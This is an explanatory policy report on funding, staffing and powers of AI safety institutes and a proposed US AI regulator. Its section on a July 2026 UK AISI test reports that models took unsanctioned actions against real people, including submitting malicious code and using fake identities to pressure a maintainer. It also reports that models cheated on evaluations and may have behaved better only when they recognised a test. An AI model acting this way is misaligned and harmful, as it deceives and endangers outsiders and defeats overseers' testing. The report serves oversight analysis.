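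CAISI+ would also be mainly a testing and research body. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the White House study whether CAISI+ needs legal powers, such as subpoenas, and then report to Congress. A regulator would need those powers from the start, along with staff to write rules, investigate violations and defend its decisions in court against companies that can afford excellent lawyers.

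The regulator's cost depends as much on its design as on its powers. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Twenty evaluators at each of five developers would cost $40 million a year at the illustrative rate, not counting the headquarters staff who would read their reports. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would leave testing to private bodies, so the government's payroll could be smaller. Somebody would still have to pay the testers, and the regulator would need enough experts to catch their mistakes.

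### Limits on pay and hiring

More money would not automatically bring in more experts. The House bill lets the Commerce Secretary bypass the usual federal hiring and pay rules for up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals. Their pay could go up to the limit that federal law sets for the Vice President, about $290,000 in 2025. Pensions, insurance and payroll taxes would add about a third, so someone paid at that limit would cost a little under $400,000, which makes that figure reasonable for the illustration.

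Fifteen people at $400,000 each would cost $6 million, which is less than a third of the $20 million in the bill and only 6% of $100 million. Most other federal employees are on a pay scale that tops out just below $200,000, so raising the budget without lifting the cap would pay mainly for people on ordinary government salaries. Some would be excellent, but they would be hard to recruit from companies that can pay several times as much.

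Obernolte (2026), in *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, also proposed deleting the sentence that limits the Secretary to 15 appointments "under this subsection". The wording is careless because the same subsection contains the Secretary's general power to hire staff for the centre. Read strictly, it could limit the centre to 15 employees in all, though the drafters presumably meant only the specially paid experts. Obernolte withdrew this amendment too, again because nobody knew the right number. A separate amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) that month had a similar hiring clause with a limit of 25, so 15 is not a standard figure.

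Kratsios told the July hearing that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to recruit them for "tours of duty", or temporary spells in government. This is probably realistic, since some experts would accept a pay cut for two years but not for twenty. But the agency would keep losing people who know how its tests work, and many would go back to the companies they had been testing, which risks regulatory capture.

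Hiring also takes time. The Federation of American Scientists expected CAISI+ to recruit its technical staff 12 to 18 months after the start and to reach full capacity only after that. Even if Congress appropriated $100 million immediately, the agency could still be small a year later.

### Comparison with established regulators

Campaigners for AI regulation often point to nuclear power, medicines and aviation, where the United States spends far more on oversight. These are approximate figures for fiscal 2024, before the federal job cuts of 2025.

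| Agency | Budget | Staff | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | $940 million | 2,800 | Mostly fees from the companies it licenses |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | $7 billion | 19,000 | A little over half from Congress, the rest from industry fees |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | $20 billion | 45,000 | Mostly taxes on air travel |

The FAA's total is the most misleading, because most of its money and staff go to air traffic control. Its aviation safety branch, which certifies aircraft and inspects airlines, had about $1.7 billion and more than 7,000 people. The FDA oversees much of the food supply as well as medicines, medical devices and tobacco. An AI regulator would not inspect food factories or direct air traffic, and it would oversee only a handful of developers.

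The NRC is a closer match because it concentrates on a limited number of dangerous installations. The United States had 94 operating power reactors in 2024, so the NRC's budget came to about $10 million per reactor, as much as CAISSI gets to study all frontier models. The comparison is a little unfair because the NRC also licenses nuclear fuel plants and thousands of users of radioactive material, and it sends resident inspectors to the power plants.

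An AI regulator would in some ways have a harder job than nuclear or aviation regulators. Reactors and aircraft change slowly and have long safety records, whereas an AI regulator would have to do research as well as inspections. Twenty-five specialists for the whole frontier industry would be fewer than the FAA had overseeing Boeing alone.

An AI regulator could therefore be much smaller than any of these agencies but cost more per employee. A budget in the low hundreds of millions of dollars seems plausible for a regulator with strong powers, though nobody has published a careful estimate for any of the three bills.

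### Making the industry pay

The companies could afford to fund this oversight. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, The Next Web reported. At that rate, CAISSI's annual budget equals a little over two hours of OpenAI's revenue, $100 million equals about 22 hours, and a levy of a quarter of one percent on OpenAI alone would raise $100 million a year. Revenue measures a company's ability to pay, not what oversight should cost. OpenAI also had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion that quarter, but a levy of this size would hardly affect it.

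Fees from the companies a regulator oversees spare taxpayers and can grow with the industry, but they can also make the regulator dependent on those companies. Since 1992, drug makers have paid the FDA fees to review new medicines, and in return the agency commits to deadlines for its decisions. Every five years, the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry, and Congress has to renew the arrangement. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed their analysis. If they were right, the harm came from the deadlines, and a legislature could charge AI companies fees without promising them deadlines.

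The small number of payers would be a bigger problem for AI. The NRC can spread its costs over dozens of plants, but an AI regulator might get most of its income from three or four developers. If fees depended on releases or sales, the regulator would cut its own budget by stopping one of them from releasing models. A company could also threaten to move its training abroad and stop paying fees.

Congress could weaken the link by setting the regulator's budget itself and sending the fees to the Treasury, so that the regulator would not have to cut staff if a company stopped paying. It could also charge companies for the computing power they use in training, whether or not the resulting model is approved. The regulator would then have no financial reason to approve a model, but it would still need Congress to appropriate its money every year.

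## How do existing AI safety institutes compare with the proposal?

UK AISI has the money and experts that Bengio and colleagues asked for in their *Science* plan, but it can't give developers orders. The EU AI Office can, though it may not have enough experts to judge when it should. CAISI, the American testing centre, has little money and no power over developers, and it lost two directors in 2026.

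The *Science* plan gives four criteria for comparing these bodies: funding, technical staff, access to models and legal authority. A fifth, independence, addresses the worry that politicians will interfere with the experts' work.

| Test | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £66 million a year | $10 million in fiscal 2026 | No current official figure |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | No current official figure | No current official figure (more than 125 staff of all kinds) |
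| Access to models | Before release, by voluntary agreement | Before release, by voluntary agreement | Can demand access by law |
| Legal authority | None over developers | None over developers | Can fine developers and restrict or recall models |
| Independence | Part of a government department | Part of the Commerce Department, with an informal line to the White House | Part of the European Commission |

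The British figures and the EU headcount are self-reported and date from 2025. The EU headcount includes lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, so the EU AI Office may well have fewer technical experts than UK AISI.

### UK AISI

Rishi Sunak's government set up a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI models in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. By its own count, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. Britain has a strong AI industry and still took about a year to recruit the first 30, so the Federation of American Scientists was probably optimistic about how quickly an expanded American centre could hire.

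UK AISI's budget, however, supports the Federation's cost estimate. It is about $85 million a year for more than 100 technical staff, which is within the Federation's range for a centre of about that size. Some of this money goes to outside researchers. In February 2026, UK AISI announced grants to 60 AI alignment projects from a £27 million fund to which several partners contributed.

UK AISI has tested models before their release since early 2024. That year it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with its American counterpart, and it later tested an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5. In 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step cyberattack simulations.

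It also studies how reliable such tests are. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. It also found that models could solve harder tasks when given more computing power. A regulator that based a legal threshold on test scores would have to deal with both problems, because a developer could dispute almost any result by challenging the test conditions.

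All of this access depends on the companies' agreement. UK AISI calls its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations", and it has separate partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but UK AISI still has no statutory power to demand access to a model or delay its release. The companies have given it unusually deep access, including to versions of their models without some of the normal safeguards. But a company that fell out with the British government could withdraw that access, and a new company might never offer it.

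UK AISI is not independent of ministers. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute sets out its purpose. When Keir Starmer's government renamed it in February 2025, it also said the institute would focus on serious security risks and not on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers could make that change without asking Parliament, though many people thought it was sensible.

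### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

A test that UK AISI ran in July 2026 is the best evidence of what a government tester can contribute and what can go wrong. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine exercise to compare two "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks for measuring hacking ability. The exercise consisted of 122 runs across seven models. The testers gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks so that they could measure the most the models could do.

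In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that in several cases the actions failed only because people were vigilant.

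Anthropic later called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reported. UK AISI shared some of the blame because nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

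UK AISI replayed the scenario to test whether the model had mistaken the people for part of the game, and published the results on 23 October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When the testers asked the model about such an attack separately, its answers often described it as harmful, so the model could recognise the harm and still attack.

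Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. UK AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the models behaved well only because they recognised a test, the public could learn little about how they behave elsewhere from a regulator's approval based on such tests.

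The case supports government testing in some ways. UK AISI saw conduct it had never observed before, published its first account within a week, and included its own mistakes. It could then investigate further without a developer commissioning the work. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of the same general kind more often than earlier OpenAI models did. However, UK AISI found the conduct partly by luck, since the July exercise was meant to measure hacking ability and not deception.

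The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but UK AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its security staff spotted unusual data leaving a test system. The staff contained the problem within about an hour, but nobody had been watching the runs as they happened. UK AISI admitted that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Supporters of an expert agency hope it will solve this same problem of outdated rules.

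The software maintainer had never agreed to take part in an experiment. UK AISI has since started restricting internet access and adding live monitoring, and it arranged for METR to review the incident independently. Better-funded testers would run more tests of more capable models, so a regulator would need strict safety rules for its own laboratories as well as the companies'.

### CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in NIST. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025 and shifted its emphasis from safety to standards and innovation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). It became CAISSI in autumn 2026, when President Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

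Between the two renamings, the centre lost most of its leadership. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director. According to ABC News, members of Congress were asking by August why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. It had not resumed by early November.

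The halt did not necessarily break any agreement with the developers. NIST's original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, but *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Google, xAI and Microsoft have also submitted models. CAISI may therefore be learning a lot about frontier AI, but outsiders can't check its work or use what it finds.

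In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

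Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, or could decide questions about cyberattacks and biological weapons on political grounds. An informal arrangement makes this harder to detect, because there is no public record of who may change a report. The halt to publication adds to the suspicion but doesn't prove it, since a centre with no permanent director might stop publishing because nobody wants to sign off on anything.

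Other people think the centre will gain influence, and perhaps money, by working closer to the president. This is plausible, because if the White House is deciding what to do about a dangerous model, an expert who can speak to the officials in charge may achieve more than one who publishes a careful report on a NIST website. But the money had not arrived by November, when CAISI's budget was still about one-eighth of UK AISI's.

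Both readings could be right, since advisers can gain influence over a decision while losing the freedom to criticise it publicly. The White House could answer much of the criticism by letting CAISI publish its test results again, with sensitive details removed, before anyone outside the centre can edit the conclusions.

### Executive Order 14409 and the auditor deadline

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to design a framework through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, based on a classified assessment of their hacking abilities. The order gave CAISI no named role, but Reuters reported in October that the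 centre takes part in the administration's testing.

The order binds federal agencies but not developers. The framework is voluntary, and nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The Congressional Research Service noted that a major developer could decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order relies on existing appropriations, so it provides no new money for the work.

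A definition based on hacking also leaves out much of what Bengio and colleagues worried about. A model that is mediocre at cyberattacks could still be dangerous if it helps someone make a pathogen or speeds up AI research without human control.

The auditor deadline comes from a separate voluntary accord, which Trump and technology executives agreed on 29 September after the summer's incidents. He then created the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. On 3 December it met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and agreed the following dates with them:

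- **31 December 2026:** Each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It will also announce a plan for technical controls, including controls to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
- **31 January 2027:** Each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance.

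These dates are not binding either. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December, yet learn nothing about its models for months. The companies will also choose and pay the auditors, which encourages the competition for lenient audits that Charlie Bullock warned about. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against a company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it, but only for the deception, not for any danger its models pose.

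Developers may still feel they have little choice. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. A company that remembers this will hesitate to refuse even a nonbinding request from the White House. Such pressure can work quickly, and it may have made the country safer. But it gives developers no published standard to meet, and it depends on what the president at the time wants.

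### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is the only regulator of the three. The European Commission set it up in early 2024, and it supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers to document these models, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

The EU AI Act places stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

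The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and seek access to the source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $40 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.2 billion. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

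This is close to the *Science* plan, but the EU law does not require a licence before release, so models would be released even if the office were too overworked to check them, as under the FRONTIER Act. The law also focuses on models that companies place on the EU market, so it is much less suited to dangers from a developer's internal use of a model. In the July test, the models attacked real people, though the versions UK AISI was testing were not on sale.

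The EU AI Office's most obvious weakness is staffing. Its 125 or so employees also handle research funding, industrial policy and coordination between member states, so only some of them work on the safety of frontier models. Commission jobs are generally open only to EU citizens, which excludes many researchers in San Francisco and London. The office can appoint outside experts, which helps, but its own staff still have to decide what to ask them.

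The Commission is also a political body that has to weigh trade and foreign policy. American officials have repeatedly attacked European technology rules as barriers to trade, and the Commission could be tempted to treat an American developer leniently in return for a concession elsewhere. The Act provides one safeguard, a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the office to a dangerous model. By early December the enforcement powers had been in effect for only four months, too short a time to know whether the Commission would use the strongest ones against a popular product.

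### Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada

Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada all set up institutes in 2024, mainly for testing, research and guidance. Canada promised C$50 million over five years, less per year than CAISSI receives. South Korea has gone furthest towards regulation with its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, but the science ministry enforces the act, while the institute provides supporting research and evaluation. These institutes can still make testing cheaper by sharing methods. UK AISI has published the results of a joint exercise on testing AI agents, and an international network of institutes met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on common practices. Neither the exercise nor the network empowers the institutes to inspect a model that a developer wants to keep private.
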